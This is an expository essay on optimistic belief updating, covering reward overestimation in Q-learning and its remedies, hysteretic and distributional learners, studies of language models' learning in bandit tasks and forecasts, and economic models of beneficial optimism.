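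Whether people face a gain or a loss may matter more than whether ego or money is at stake. When Engelmann and colleagues had people judge striped patterns, those who stood to lose money were too optimistic, while those who stood to gain it were not. Barron and Gonzalez-Fernandez both offered gains. The belief-update task mostly concerns misfortunes such as illness and robbery, where a comforting belief relieves fear. Repeating Barron's experiment with a £10 loss on the red urn instead of a £10 bonus on the blue one would test whether fear of a loss is enough to make people optimistic when they know exactly how informative each clue is.

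## Reinforcement-learning algorithms that overestimate rewards

A learner can become too optimistic even if it gives good and bad news equal weight. This happens when it judges a choice by the best option that the choice leads to, as the widely used algorithm Q-learning does.

### The highest of several estimates

In a bandit task, a choice brings a reward and nothing more. In most tasks that interest engineers, it also determines which choices come next. Suppose the commuter's bus takes her to an interchange with ten onward lines. Q-learning counts the value of the best onward line as part of the outcome of taking that bus:

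Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Q(s, a) is the estimated value of action a in situation s, r is the immediate reward, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next situation, s′. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. The expression in square brackets is still a prediction error, and α is the same for good and bad surprises.

The overestimate comes from taking the maximum of several noisy estimates. Suppose all ten lines are worth 0, and the commuter's estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten averages 1.54, because it usually belongs to a line on which she has been lucky. That average is 0.56 with two lines and 2.51 with a hundred. She uses the highest estimate to value the bus that leads to the interchange,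 so she overrates that bus, and then any choice that leads to it.

The highest estimate can be too high even if the errors are not random or independent. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, prove that if the errors of ten such estimates average zero and their squares average 1, the highest estimate is too high by at least 1/3. Underestimates spread less easily because the algorithm uses the highest estimate, which is less likely to belong to an underrated action. Lee (2026), in *Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning*, derives separate bounds for the two kinds of error. The bound on overestimates shrinks more slowly, although the overestimates themselves may not do so in every run.

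Q-learning can greatly overestimate the value of actions. In *Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt (2010) used it to estimate the value of 170 roulette bets of $1 each, and of walking away, which pays nothing. Almost every bet loses 5.3 cents on average. With a discount factor of 0.95, and after 100,000 updates of every action, Q-learning valued each bet at between $22.63 and $22.67. It overestimated the bets almost equally, so their ranking hardly mattered. But walking away ends the game, so its estimate includes no inflated future value, and a player who trusted these estimates would always keep betting.

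That experiment used a learning rate of 1/n on the nth update. This plain averaging did well in stable bandit tasks, but here it makes errors last. If all the bets share an error, each update passes 95% of it back to them, so the nth update multiplies the error by 1 − 0.05/n. More than half of an early error remains after 100,000 updates. With a rate that fell more slowly, the bets' values came down to about $9.60, which is still far too high.

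Using the highest estimated action value can speed up learning, which gives designers a reason to keep it. In simulations in *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025), value estimates converged faster with this maximum than with an average over the actions the learner would actually take, but noise made the estimates based on the maximum settle too high.

### Choosing with one estimate and valuing with another

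Van Hasselt's remedy, double Q-learning, keeps two sets of estimates and trains them on different experiences. It uses one set to pick the best next action and the other to estimate that action's value. If the commuter's first set overrates line 7 because of a few lucky mornings, those mornings have not inflated the second set's estimate for that line. In the example with ten worthless lines, the estimated value of the interchange is then 0 on average, which is its true value.

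When the options differ in value, double Q-learning underestimates the best one on average. Suppose one option is worth 1 and another 0, and both sets of estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 1. The first set picks the better option 76% of the time, so the second set's estimate for the chosen option averages 0.76. The maximum of a single set averages 1.20. Since the better option is worth 1, double Q-learning underestimates it by 0.24, slightly more than the 0.20 by which the single maximum overestimates it.

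In 2015, van Hasselt and colleagues tested the idea on Atari video games. They started from DQN, which trains a neural network to estimate the value of each joystick action from the screen. DQN already used an older copy of its network to compute the value of the next situation. In their version, Double DQN, the current network selects the next action and the older copy estimates its value.

DQN overestimated its future rewards in all 49 games. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, its scores fell as its estimates grew enormously. Double DQN raised the median score from 93.5% to 114.7%, on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester scores 100%. In Asterix, the score rose from 70% to 180%.

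By the raw scores, Double DQN did worse than DQN in 18 of the 49 games, though the researchers had kept settings tuned for DQN. In Pong, DQN played optimally despite slightly overestimating its rewards. As in the bandit tasks, inflated values reduce reward only if they change which action has the highest estimated value.

### Where overestimation stands now

Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) found in *Deep Double Q-learning* that Double DQN still overestimates in 56 of 57 Atari games, because the older copy of a network shares most of the current network's errors. They trained two sets of estimates, each valuing the actions chosen by the other, as in the original double Q-learning. This reduced overestimation in 42 games and raised the overall score by 31%.

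Reducing overestimation further did not improve performance. When Nagarajan and colleagues gave each of the two sets of estimates its own network, instead of having them share most of one, the algorithm often underestimated its rewards, and its advantage over Double DQN fell to 23%. When they also stored the two networks' experiences separately, overestimation fell again and performance became much worse. But each network then had less experience to learn from, so the drop in performance does not show that optimism itself was useful.

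Some optimism may still help a learner that acts on its own estimates. If it overrates an action, it will try that action, get less reward than expected and lower the estimate, gathering some evidence as it does so. It doesn't test underrated actions in this way, so those errors can persist. Nagarajan and colleagues conclude, as others had, that overestimation can help or harm depending on the situation.

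The size of the error also depends on the number of actions. *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning* (2026) compares several algorithms in bandit tasks with many options. Double Q-learning and a related method underestimated the value of the best option, the other existing methods overestimated it, and both errors grew with the number of options. The problem is acute for teams of learners, because each added member multiplies the number of joint actions. But *QSIM* (2026) proves that for normally distributed errors, the overestimate grows no faster than the square root of the number of members.

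Methods that keep value estimates from growing can reduce reward. *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not* (2026) reports tests on a simulated walking robot, with an automatic check for runaway value estimates. The check flagged 17 of 32 ordinary training runs and none of the 32 runs with layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network. But in the pairs where neither run was flagged, the normalized network earned only about a third as much reward as the ordinary one.

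Another approach is to offset the upward bias of the maximum by deliberately learning at unequal rates from outcomes above and below the estimate. *Moderate Actor-Critic Methods* (2025) lowers inflated estimates with expectiles, the values that learners with unequal rates reach in the long run. Designers also use expectiles to raise estimates. *GAS* (2026) gives the example of a weight of 0.9 on outcomes above the estimate and 0.1 on those below, an asymmetry ratio of 9. As the ratio grows, the estimate approaches the highest value in the data, so it can be used in place of the maximum.

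### Optimism about a partner

Hysteretic Q-learning makes a learner optimistic by using a lower learning rate for bad surprises than for good ones. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2007), in *Hysteretic Q-Learning*, designed it for teams whose members share a reward but cannot see each other's actions. Each member sometimes tries actions at random while learning, so a good action can bring a bad result because of what a partner did. A learner with equal rates for good and bad surprises will then undervalue that action.

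One of their tests was the climbing game, in which two players each choose a, b or c and both receive the same payoff. The last two columns show what the first player learns about each action while the second chooses at random:

| First player's action | Partner plays a | Partner plays b | Partner plays c | Learned value, k = 1 | Learned value, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.3 | 6.7 |
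| b | −30 | 7 | 6 | −5.7 | 4.8 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1.7 | 4.2 |

The players do best when both play *a*. An even-handed learner ranks *a* last because of the −30 and settles on the safe *c*. With k = 10, a learner with the same experience ranks *a* first. The second player's payoffs differ slightly, but *a* again ranks first.

Matignon and colleagues gave two learning agents a learning rate of 0.1 for good surprises and 0.01 for bad ones. After 7,500 rounds, the pair chose the best joint action in 99.5% of trials, compared with 12.1% for ordinary Q-learning. A bad outcome is weaker evidence against an agent's action here because the other agent may have caused it, as with the hidden agent who forced losses on a slot machine.

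That reasoning fails when bad outcomes come from chance. In a second version of the game, both players receive 14 or 0 with equal probability when both play b, so the average payoff is still 7. If her partner keeps playing b, a learner with k = 10 comes to value b at 12.7, more than the 11 she could get if both played a, so she has no reason to change.

No fixed ratio avoids both mistakes. She will value the risky option b below 11 only if the ratio is under about 3.7. But while their partners choose at random, both players will rank option a first only if the ratio is above 7. Success then depends on how quickly the players stop exploring.

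In their 2012 comparison, *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat tuned that schedule for the best results. Hysteretic learners found the best joint action in 100% of trials with fixed payoffs and in 82% when only the payoff for b with b was random. They never found it when every payoff was random, even though the average payoffs were the same. In another game, with several steps and a large penalty for failing to coordinate, they succeeded in every trial with fixed payoffs but in 39% with one random payoff, even though the researchers had lowered the ratio from 10 to 2.

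Ideally, the ratio should fall as partners explore less, because a bad outcome is then stronger evidence about the action. Lenient learners work roughly this way, ignoring most bad outcomes at first and gradually coming to weight good and bad outcomes equally. According to *Lenient Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), they have found better joint strategies than hysteretic learners in small games with random rewards. They are also harder to tune. Hysteretic rates remain in use, and *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) presents them as a way to stop learners from discarding good actions too early.

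### Many asymmetries in one learner

An algorithm can also contain optimistic parts without being optimistic as a whole. Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the whole range of rewards an action might bring, not just the average. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a common version in which a network has many outputs, each with a different value of τ between 0 and 1. Each output's estimate moves up with a weight of τ when the outcome is higher than the estimate, and down with a weight of 1 − τ when it is lower.

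The size of the surprise does not affect the size of the step, unlike in the two-rate rule. The estimate therefore settles at the τ quantile, the value that a share τ of outcomes falls below. The output with τ = 0.5 estimates the median. The output with τ = 0.9 has an asymmetry ratio of 9 and estimates a value that only one outcome in ten exceeds.

Suppose a machine pays 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 coins with equal probability, and five outputs have τ set to 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. They learn the values 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The last output far overestimates the average payment and the first far underestimates it, but the mean of all five is exactly 2. An algorithm that chooses by this mean is risk-neutral. A designer who wants a more cautious algorithm can have it choose by the lowest outputs alone, with no further training.

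How the algorithm combines its outputs matters, because their simple mean could be wrong if each output instead followed the two-rate rule. For an option that pays 1 with a 20% chance, learners with ratios of 1/9, 1/3, 1, 3 and 9 have an average long-run value of 0.28, although the learner with a ratio of 1 reaches the correct value of 0.2.

Algorithms that predict the whole range of possible rewards, rather than only the mean, can still overestimate them. An algorithm that picks the next action by its highest estimated mean tends to favour actions whose rewards it has overestimated by chance, and it then learns from the chosen action's entire range of predicted rewards. To counter this, *D2 Actor Critic* (2025) trains two networks and learns from whichever predicts the lower average reward.

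### Bonuses that shrink

Exploration bonuses also raise the apparent value of an action, but they do so deliberately and shrink as evidence accumulates. If the commuter adds 1/√n to her estimate for a bus she has taken n times, the bonus is 1 after one ride, 0.1 after a hundred and 0.01 after ten thousand. If she instead learned three times as fast from good news as from bad (k = 3), and the true chance were one half, her long-run estimate would be 0.25 too high, and more rides would not reduce the error.

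The overestimate that comes from taking a maximum can also shrink as more evidence makes the estimates less noisy. In a simple task that *ADDQ* (2025) analyses, the lower bound on this overestimate falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of episodes, about as fast as the bonus in the example. Unlike the bonus, however, the overestimate does not steer the learner towards the options with the most uncertain values. Van Hasselt and colleagues stress that it appears only after the learner has updated its values, so the learner treats the inflated value as established.

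A designer can add a bonus to each action's estimated value that is large enough to cover the likely error in the estimate. The sum is then an upper limit on the action's plausible value, and the learner tries the action with the highest limit. If that action is not good, the learner finds out by trying it.

Bonuses can grow too large when each value is used to calculate the next, as in Q-learning. Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025) deal with this in *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* by adding an imaginary state that gives the maximum reward forever. The less data the algorithm has on an action, the more weight it gives to the possibility that the action leads there. This keeps the action's estimated value high, but never above the most that any action could yield. As evidence accumulates, the bonus and the imaginary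 state's influence both fade.

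## Language models as learners and forecasters

The algorithms in the previous section learn by adjusting stored numbers. A language model can learn a bandit task without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. Researchers list the earlier choices and outcomes in the prompt, ask the model for its next choice, and add that choice and its outcome to the list. They can then fit learning rates to the model's choices as they would to a person's, with the same risks of error.

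### Slot machines in a prompt

Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, were the first to look for asymmetric updating in this way. They used Claude v1.3, a model now several generations old, and set its sampling temperature to zero so that it always gave its most probable answer. Their first task copied the experiment of Lefebvre, Lebreton and colleagues, but replaced the four pairs of symbols with four casinos, each containing two slot machines. Each machine again had a 25% or 75% chance of paying, and they showed the model only the payout from the machine it chose.

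Over 50 simulations, the fitted learning rates averaged 0.87 for good surprises and 0.10 for bad ones, a ratio of 8.7, compared with 1.6 for the people in the original experiment. Suppose a learner with these rates values both machines in a casino at 0.5, counting a win as 1. One win raises a machine's value to 0.94, and it takes six losses in a row to bring it back below 0.5. A Bayesian learner with a flat prior would prefer the other machine after one win and two losses.

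In the second task, the model visited one casino at a time, 40 times each. Half the casinos were rich, with reward chances of 0.9 and 0.6, and half were poor, with chances of 0.4 and 0.1. In half the blocks, the prompt also gave the outcome of the machine the model had not chosen. With this full feedback, the model's fitted learning rates showed the same confirmation pattern as people's.

The third task tested whether the model learned differently from its own choices than from someone else's. On half of the visits in some blocks, the prompt said that "someone else" had played and gave the result. After the model's own choices, the fitted learning rates were 0.35 for good surprises and 0.08 for bad ones. For the other player's choices, a single rate described the model's behaviour better than two. Chambon and colleagues had found the same difference between free and forced choices in people.

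### Agents trained to be nearly optimal

To find out why a language model would learn this way, Schubert and colleagues trained small neural networks on bandit tasks alone. For each of 5,000 training episodes, they drew every machine's chance of paying at random from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely. As the network played, they adjusted its weights to increase its earnings. They then froze the weights and gave these meta-trained agents the same three tasks.

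The agents earned more than Claude or people did, and their fitted learning rates showed the same three patterns. Earlier research had found that networks trained this way come close to the best possible strategy. Schubert and colleagues concluded that asymmetric updating is rational in these tasks and that optimism in people "may not be a bias after all".

The agents' near-optimality is a reason to doubt this conclusion. If they are close to optimal, their learning rates should fall with every play, as a Bayesian learner's do. But all the fitted models assumed constant learning rates, and Godara showed that fitting such models can produce a confirmation pattern even for Bayesian learners that have none. The two-rate model fit the agents in the first task better than the one-rate model, with an average probability of 0.99, but neither model allowed the rate to fall.

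The value of exploring doesn't support the conclusion either. With partial feedback, an optimal learner in effect adds an exploration bonus to its estimate of each machine's value, and the bonus usually shrinks after each play, whether the play wins or loses. The learner acts on the sum of the two, which therefore rises less after a win and falls more after a loss than the estimate alone. By itself, this would make the learner look pessimistic.

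The agents may also have been optimal only for an impatient player. During training, each step of delay reduced a reward's weight by 20%, so a reward five steps away counted about a third as much as an immediate one. In the first task, the player returns to a given casino only every fourth visit on average. An agent trained this way therefore has less reason to test the other machine and more reason to stay with one that has already paid.

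The results for choices made by someone else are also hard to interpret. The agents were not told about another player, and only digits in their input marked a choice as imposed. They still showed the difference between free and imposed choices, so nothing like a sense of control is needed to produce it. A habit of repeating one's own choices could also produce the difference, because it would affect only the learning rates fitted to those choices. None of the fitted models allowed for such a habit, but language models might well have one, since they are trained to continue text and the prompt is largely a list of the machines they have already named.

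Claude's early choices in each casino would help to separate these explanations. A falling learning rate can explain why a learner stays with a machine after a run of late losses, but not why it stays after one win and two losses at the start. If Claude often stayed at that point, it either learned more from wins than from losses or had a habit of repeating its choices.

### Rich and poor casinos

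The formula for the best ratio gives a second test of whether the asymmetry is rational. The table compares the true gap between two machines with the gap that a learner with a ratio of 4.4 would see, which is Claude's fitted ratio for its own choices in the third task:

| Chances of paying | Best ratio | True gap | Learned gap at k = 4.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.4 | 3.7 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| 0.25 and 0.75 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
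| 0.6 and 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.11 |

Claude's ratio is close to ideal in the poor casinos and far too high in the rich ones. If the noise in its choices matched an inverse temperature of 5, it would pick the better machine 89% of the time in a poor casino but only 63% in a rich one. An even-handed learner would pick it 82% of the time in both. Compared with that learner, Claude would win about 6 fewer times per 100 visits in the rich casino and about 2 more in the poor one.

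If the asymmetry followed the payoffs, it should therefore shrink or reverse in the rich casinos. Schubert and colleagues fitted the same learning rates to both kinds of casino and did not report them separately, so their results cannot show whether it did. The test would apply mainly to the blocks with partial feedback, because the confirmation pattern widens the gap in both rich and poor casinos. The loss would also be smaller for a model at zero temperature if it always chose the machine it valued more, because its values for the two machines stay in the correct order on average.

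Later experiments leave the same gap. In *CogBench*, Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2024) gave the first task to 35 language models. Of the seven well-known models they highlight, including GPT-4 and Claude-2, almost all had a very strong optimism bias, measured as α+ minus α−. Yet all seven scored well. The best ratio of α+ to α− in this task is 1, so a strong asymmetry should have lowered a noisy learner's score. Either the models' choices had too little noise for the asymmetry to matter, or the fitted learning rates exaggerated it.

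Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024), in *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners*, gave GPT-4 and three other models five bandit tasks with full feedback. The fitted learning rates averaged 0.48 for confirming news and 0.17 for disconfirming news, a ratio of 2.9. One task included a poor pair of machines, with chances of reward of 0.1 and 0.4, and a rich pair, with chances of 0.6 and 0.9. Hayes and colleagues fitted the same rates to both pairs, but they ended each task by having the models choose between machines from different pairs, without feedback. These choices give some idea of what the models had learned.

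A learner with a ratio of 2.9 that usually chose the better machine in each pair would value the 40% machine at 0.66 and the 60% machine at 0.34. If offered both, it would probably choose the worse machine nearly always.

The models did not do this. In this task, 85% of their final choices were correct. They chose a machine that had been the better of its pair over one that had been the worse of its pair about 76% of the time. These figures imply that they chose the 40% machine over the 60% machine at most about half the time. The learning rates are averages over five tasks, so the asymmetry may have been weaker in this one. Still, the models' values seem less distorted than the fitted rates imply, as we would expect if a falling learning rate or a habit had shown up in the fit as a bias.

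In three of the other tasks, the models did overrate machines that had been the better of their pair. Hayes and colleagues think this happened because the models judged each outcome partly by comparing it with the other machine's outcome, which is a different distortion from learning unequally from good and bad outcomes.

### Choices that hardly ever change

More recent models can keep choosing the same option even when it often fails. Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, asked DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 to search for gold on one of two planets, X or Y. Each model made 100 visits per run, with 200 runs for each setting. When both planets had gold on 25% of visits and the sampling temperature was zero, DeepSeek and Gemini-2.5 switched planets after only 3% of failures, and GPT-4.1 after 9%. In at least 90% of runs, each model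 made at least 80% of its visits to one planet.

This persistence did not reduce the amount of gold the models found, because the planets were equally good. In a second condition, planet X had gold on 75% of visits and planet Y on 25%. At zero temperature, the models chose X 95% to 98% of the time. In 100 visits, GPT-4.1 found gold about 73 times and Gemini-2.5 about 74 times, close to the 75 expected from always choosing X.

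The second condition favored the models, however, because they nearly always tried planet X first and X was always the better planet. If Y had been better, a lucky first visit to X could have led a model to keep choosing it, and a run spent entirely on the worse planet would yield about 25 finds instead of 75. Wang and colleagues did not test the models with Y as the better planet, so their results do not show how often this would happen.

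Wang and colleagues fitted only one learning rate, so their study can't show whether the models learned more from good news. Their fit also seems to miss much of the models' persistence. They capped the inverse temperature at 5, and almost every estimate hit the cap. If a model values planet X at 0.25, its true rate, and planet Y at 0, where the fit starts all values, the softmax rule at the cap predicts a 78% chance of staying with X. DeepSeek and Gemini-2.5 stayed after 97% of failures.

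Wang and colleagues interpret the estimates at the cap as a sign that the models really choose almost deterministically. They suggest adding perseveration to the fit to check whether the cap had obscured a flaw in the fit. The same check matters for asymmetric updating. Researchers who fitted two learning rates to these choices without allowing for perseveration would probably find strong optimism, because a very low α− would keep a planet's value high through a long series of failures.

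### Do language models make optimistic forecasts?

A model could also be optimistic before it receives any news. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, tested 16 models on 60 short scenarios, such as a person taking an exam. They asked each model for the probability of the good outcome and, separately, for the probability of the bad one. They then calculated

Skew = P(good) − [100 − P(bad)]

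in percentage points. They call a positive score optimistic and a negative score pessimistic. By this measure, 14 of the 16 models were optimistic, with scores from +4.2 to +16.6. The exceptions were two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 at −5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at −7.7. When a scenario stated the probability outright, all the models repeated it correctly and scored zero.

However, the formula equals P(good) + P(bad) − 100, so it measures how far the two answers are from adding up to 100, not optimism. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of failure when the true odds are even is optimistic but scores zero. The model in Cho and Koshiyama's own example, which rates a startup's chance of success at 70% and its chance of failure at 15%, would score −15 and count as pessimistic.

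The average answers behind two of the scores show how much this matters:

| Model | P(good) | P(bad) | Skew | P(good) if the two are rescaled to add up to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 | 50.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 | 47.0 |

The two models are almost 21 points apart on Skew, but once their answers are rescaled, the probabilities they give good outcomes differ by less than 4 points. Sonnet leans a little towards the bad outcomes. GPT-5.4-mini hardly leans either way, and Cho and Koshiyama acknowledge that its score comes from inflating both answers. The finding that 14 of 16 models are optimistic should therefore be read as a finding that those models' probabilities add up to more than 100%.

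The same applies to the results on post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Cho and Koshiyama compared 11 models before and after it. The score fell in all five pairs of Qwen models, by 6 to 16 points, and rose in all four pairs of Llama models, by 15 to 41 points. Post-training clearly changes how models answer such questions. For example, the answers of the smallest Llama model added up to about 66 before post-training and 107 afterwards, but we can't tell from that whether the model became more hopeful.

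A forecaster who starts with an overly optimistic estimate may still learn equally from good and bad news, so even a sound measure of optimism in forecasts would not measure optimistic updating. To measure updating, researchers need an estimate before the news, an estimate after it, and good and bad news of equal strength.

### When news arrives

*OptimismBench* includes one experiment of this kind, with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet. Adding a favourable sentence to a scenario raised the models' estimates by 13 to 15 points, and adding an unfavourable one lowered them by 7 to 10. This difference is not clear evidence of optimistic updating, because the sentences were not equally informative. In one example, the good news is that a startup's founder has ten years of experience in the industry, and the bad news is that the founder has never run a startup before.

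The rarer of two possible pieces of news should move a belief further. Suppose a third of founders fit the first description and the rest fit the second. A Bayesian who raises her estimate by 14 points for the first group must lower it by 7 points for the second, because her expected change has to be zero. So the models' unequal updates could be entirely rational.

In the clearest comparison of good and bad news so far, the asymmetry runs the other way. Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, used the records of 2,000 intensive-care patients. They gave a small open model, Qwen3-8B, a patient's earlier measurements and its own earlier estimate of the risk that the patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours. They then invented new measurements that were either worse or better than the earlier ones. In the strongest version, the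 patient's breathing rate changed by 14 breaths a minute, blood oxygen by 7 percentage points and the flow of extra oxygen by 4 litres a minute. They did this for 4,545 points in the patients' records:

| Strength of the change | Risk estimate after worse measurements | Risk estimate after better measurements | Difference after adjusting for room to move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle | +16.4 points | −11.7 points | −0.03 |
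| Moderate | +30.9 points | −18.7 points | +0.06 |
| Strong | +45.2 points | −25.6 points | +0.16 |

The last column adjusts for how far each estimate could move, since an estimate of 20% can rise by 80 points but fall by only 20. Zeng and Zhang divided each change by the largest change possible in that direction, then subtracted the result for better measurements from the result for worse ones. A positive figure means bad news had more effect.

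This adjustment can make an unbiased doctor look biased, because Bayes' rule works on odds. Suppose she puts a risk at 20% and receives evidence that multiplies or divides the odds by ten. Her estimate should rise to 71% or fall to 2.4%. The rise covers 64% of the distance to 100%, and the fall covers 88% of the distance to zero, so she would appear to respond more to good news. At low starting risks, the adjustment should therefore understate a stronger response to bad news. Yet Zeng and Zhang found the largest tilt towards bad news, 0.32, in the patients whose earlier estimates were lowest, so the adjustment does not explain that result.

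The choice of measurements might explain this. Zeng and Zhang matched the size of the good and bad news in breaths, percentage points and litres, but equal changes can differ in medical importance. A fall in blood oxygen from 96% to 89% is alarming, while a rise can only reach 100%, which changes little. A patient who breathes 18 times a minute cannot improve by 14 breaths. Low-risk patients probably have the most normal measurements and so the least room to improve. A careful doctor would also respond more to the worse measurements, so the study doesn't establish that the model was pessimistic. Zeng and Zhang tested eight models elsewhere in the study, but used only Qwen3-8B to compare good and bad news.

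They also tested how much an earlier forecast influences the next one. When they held the patient's current measurements fixed and raised the earlier estimate in the prompt by 10 points, the new estimate rose by about 3. If each later estimate carried over the same share, an optimistic start would fade quickly, from 10 points too hopeful to about 3 at the next estimate and 1 at the one after.

Other studies of how models revise beliefs do not separate good news from bad. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, tested 15 model configurations, including recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each estimated the probability of a statement before and after reading a sentence that made the statement more or less likely. On average, every configuration's estimates moved in the right direction, by 16 to 29 points. But a sentence that makes a statement more likely is not necessarily good news,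 and the data include no standard for how large each revision should be.

A model can respond very differently to evidence depending on whether it agrees with the model's first answer. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), a model answered a question and then received advice. When the model could not see its first answer, opposing advice changed its confidence 2.58 times as much as it should under Bayes' rule, while supporting advice changed it only 1.1 times as much. This reverses the confirmation pattern found with slot machines, perhaps because a model treats opposing advice in a conversation as a correction, while a loss on a slot machine comes with no statement that the choice was wrong.

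Rigid choice is also not a general trait of language models. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) tests whether reasoning models' beliefs moved in predictable directions, or moved too much for the uncertainty they resolved, as the models searched for good experimental conditions. The models overreacted to new data, most of all at the first step, when they gave up much of what they had initially believed.

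### The test that is still missing

Schubert and colleagues left open whether language models also learn more from good news when this is not rational. They proposed starting with an experiment by Globig and colleagues in which people judged a factory they could not influence. As of December 2026, no study appears to have given a language model that task, or any other task that compares equally strong good and bad news when optimism cannot raise the reward.

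The experiment would be easy to run, and a large asymmetry would be easy to detect. A model that gave good items 8.7 times the weight of bad ones, the ratio fitted to Claude v1.3, would soon be almost certain that it was in the desirable kind of factory, whichever kind it was in. At a ratio of about 1.08, the estimate for people, the model would usually still reach the right answer, and researchers would need many trials to detect the bias.

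They would also have to control whether the model can calculate the answer. In *CogBench*, asking five models to reason step by step brought their probability estimates about 9% closer to Bayes' rule on average. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) find in *Behavioral Economics of AI* that large, advanced models often give rational answers in tasks about beliefs. A current model that knows the factory's proportions could work out the odds. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), large models came close to Bayes' rule by default but imitated motivated updating accurately when the prompt asked for it. The experiment would therefore need one condition with written reasoning and one without, and a prompt that mentions the investment without suggesting how an investor should feel.

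## Whether a bias that costs accuracy can still pay

In the factory task, optimism led people to make only about one extra mistake in 550 visits, but it earned them nothing. The payments did not reflect other possible benefits of optimism, such as a more pleasant wait or the will to keep trying. Economists and biologists have built models in which benefits like these outweigh the loss of accuracy. Each model depends on conditions that many important decisions do not meet.

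### Enjoying good things in advance

Brunnermeier and Parker (2005), in *Optimal Expectations*, assume that people enjoy expecting good things. The best belief for such a person balances that pleasure against the harm from worse decisions. When the bias is small, the gain in pleasure usually grows in proportion to the bias, while the loss grows only with its square.

Suppose a woman has a 50% chance of a £1,000 bonus and must decide today what share of it to commit to a holiday. It is best to commit all of it if the bonus comes and none if it does not. The harm from a wrong choice is £100 times the square of the gap between the share she commits and the best share. On average, she does best to commit a share equal to her chance of the bonus. If she commits 50%, the harm is £25 whether or not the bonus comes. If she believes her chance is 60% and commits that share, the harm is £16 if the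 bonus comes and £36 if it does not, an average of £26. Overestimating her chance by 10 percentage points therefore loses her £1 on average.

If each extra percentage point of belief gives her 20p worth of pleasure while she waits, she gets these results:

| Believed chance | Extra pleasure | Loss from a worse decision | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | £0.20 | £0.01 | £0.19 |
| 0.60 | £2.00 | £1.00 | £1.00 |
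| 0.70 | £4.00 | £4.00 | £0 |
| 0.80 | £6.00 | £9.00 | −£3.00 |

If s is the pleasure of being certain (£20 here) and L is the scale of the harm (£100), the best overestimate is s/(2L), or 10 percentage points. If mistakes did ten times as much harm, it would be 1 point. Brunnermeier and Parker therefore expect people to be more accurate when they have more to lose from a biased belief.

But people also tend to hope more strongly when an outcome matters more. If s and L both rise tenfold, the best overestimate is still 10 points, and the loss from worse decisions rises from £1 to £10. So the model doesn't imply that people will be realistic about the most important things in their lives.

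*Economic Models of Optimism* (Caballero and López-Pérez, 2020) describes research by Oster and colleagues on people at risk of Huntington's disease, an inherited disorder that destroys nerve cells. Many underestimated their risk, refused to be tested and lived as if they did not carry the gene. People who knew they carried it made different decisions about marriage, retirement and money. The years of hope that optimism gives an untested person may be worth a great deal, but the chance to plan for a shorter working life may be too.

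Brunnermeier and Parker's own financial example also produces large losses. People can keep their wealth in safe bonds, or bet for or against a stock that has a 75% chance of gaining about 22% and otherwise loses about 59%. Most people (78%) overestimate the chance of a gain, putting it at 82%, and buy a little of the stock. The other 22% underestimate it, putting it at 38%, and bet two thirds of their wealth against the stock. Given the risk aversion the example assumes, this bet is as bad for them as losing 7% of their wealth outright. While they wait for the outcome, they feel about 9% richer, and the model counts the waiting as half of their well-being. Someone who cares mainly about how much money she ends up with should not want these beliefs.

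For the loss to be second-order, people must also be able to adjust their choice by degrees. In a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to have an operation, all the harm from a bias comes at the point where it changes the answer.

Caballero and López-Pérez find strong evidence that people's wishes shape their beliefs, but only mixed support for the more specific predictions of models of wishful thinking. In Engelmann and colleagues' experiments, for instance, a larger prize for accuracy reduced bias only when people could get better evidence by making more effort.

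### Getting oneself to try

In Brunnermeier and Parker's main model, acting on a false belief is always a loss. Bénabou and Tirole (2002) argue in *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation* that it can help, because people often give up on things they would have wanted to do.

A student might have a project that takes effort she counts as a loss of 30 points and brings her 100 points later if it succeeds. When she plans ahead, she wants to do it if its chance of success is above 30%. But when the day comes, she gives later rewards only 60% of their value, so she will start only if she thinks the chance is above 50%. If the true chance is 40% and she knows it, she gives up, although by her earlier judgement the project would gain her 10 points on average. She would have started if she had overestimated the chance at 60%.

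Overestimating her chances by 20 percentage points is ideal for this student, because she then starts exactly the projects she would have chosen in advance. Overestimating them by 40 percentage points would lead her to start projects with a 15% chance of success, which lose her 15 points on average. A student with a strong will already starts projects once their chance of success reaches 30%, so overconfidence can only lead her to start bad ones.

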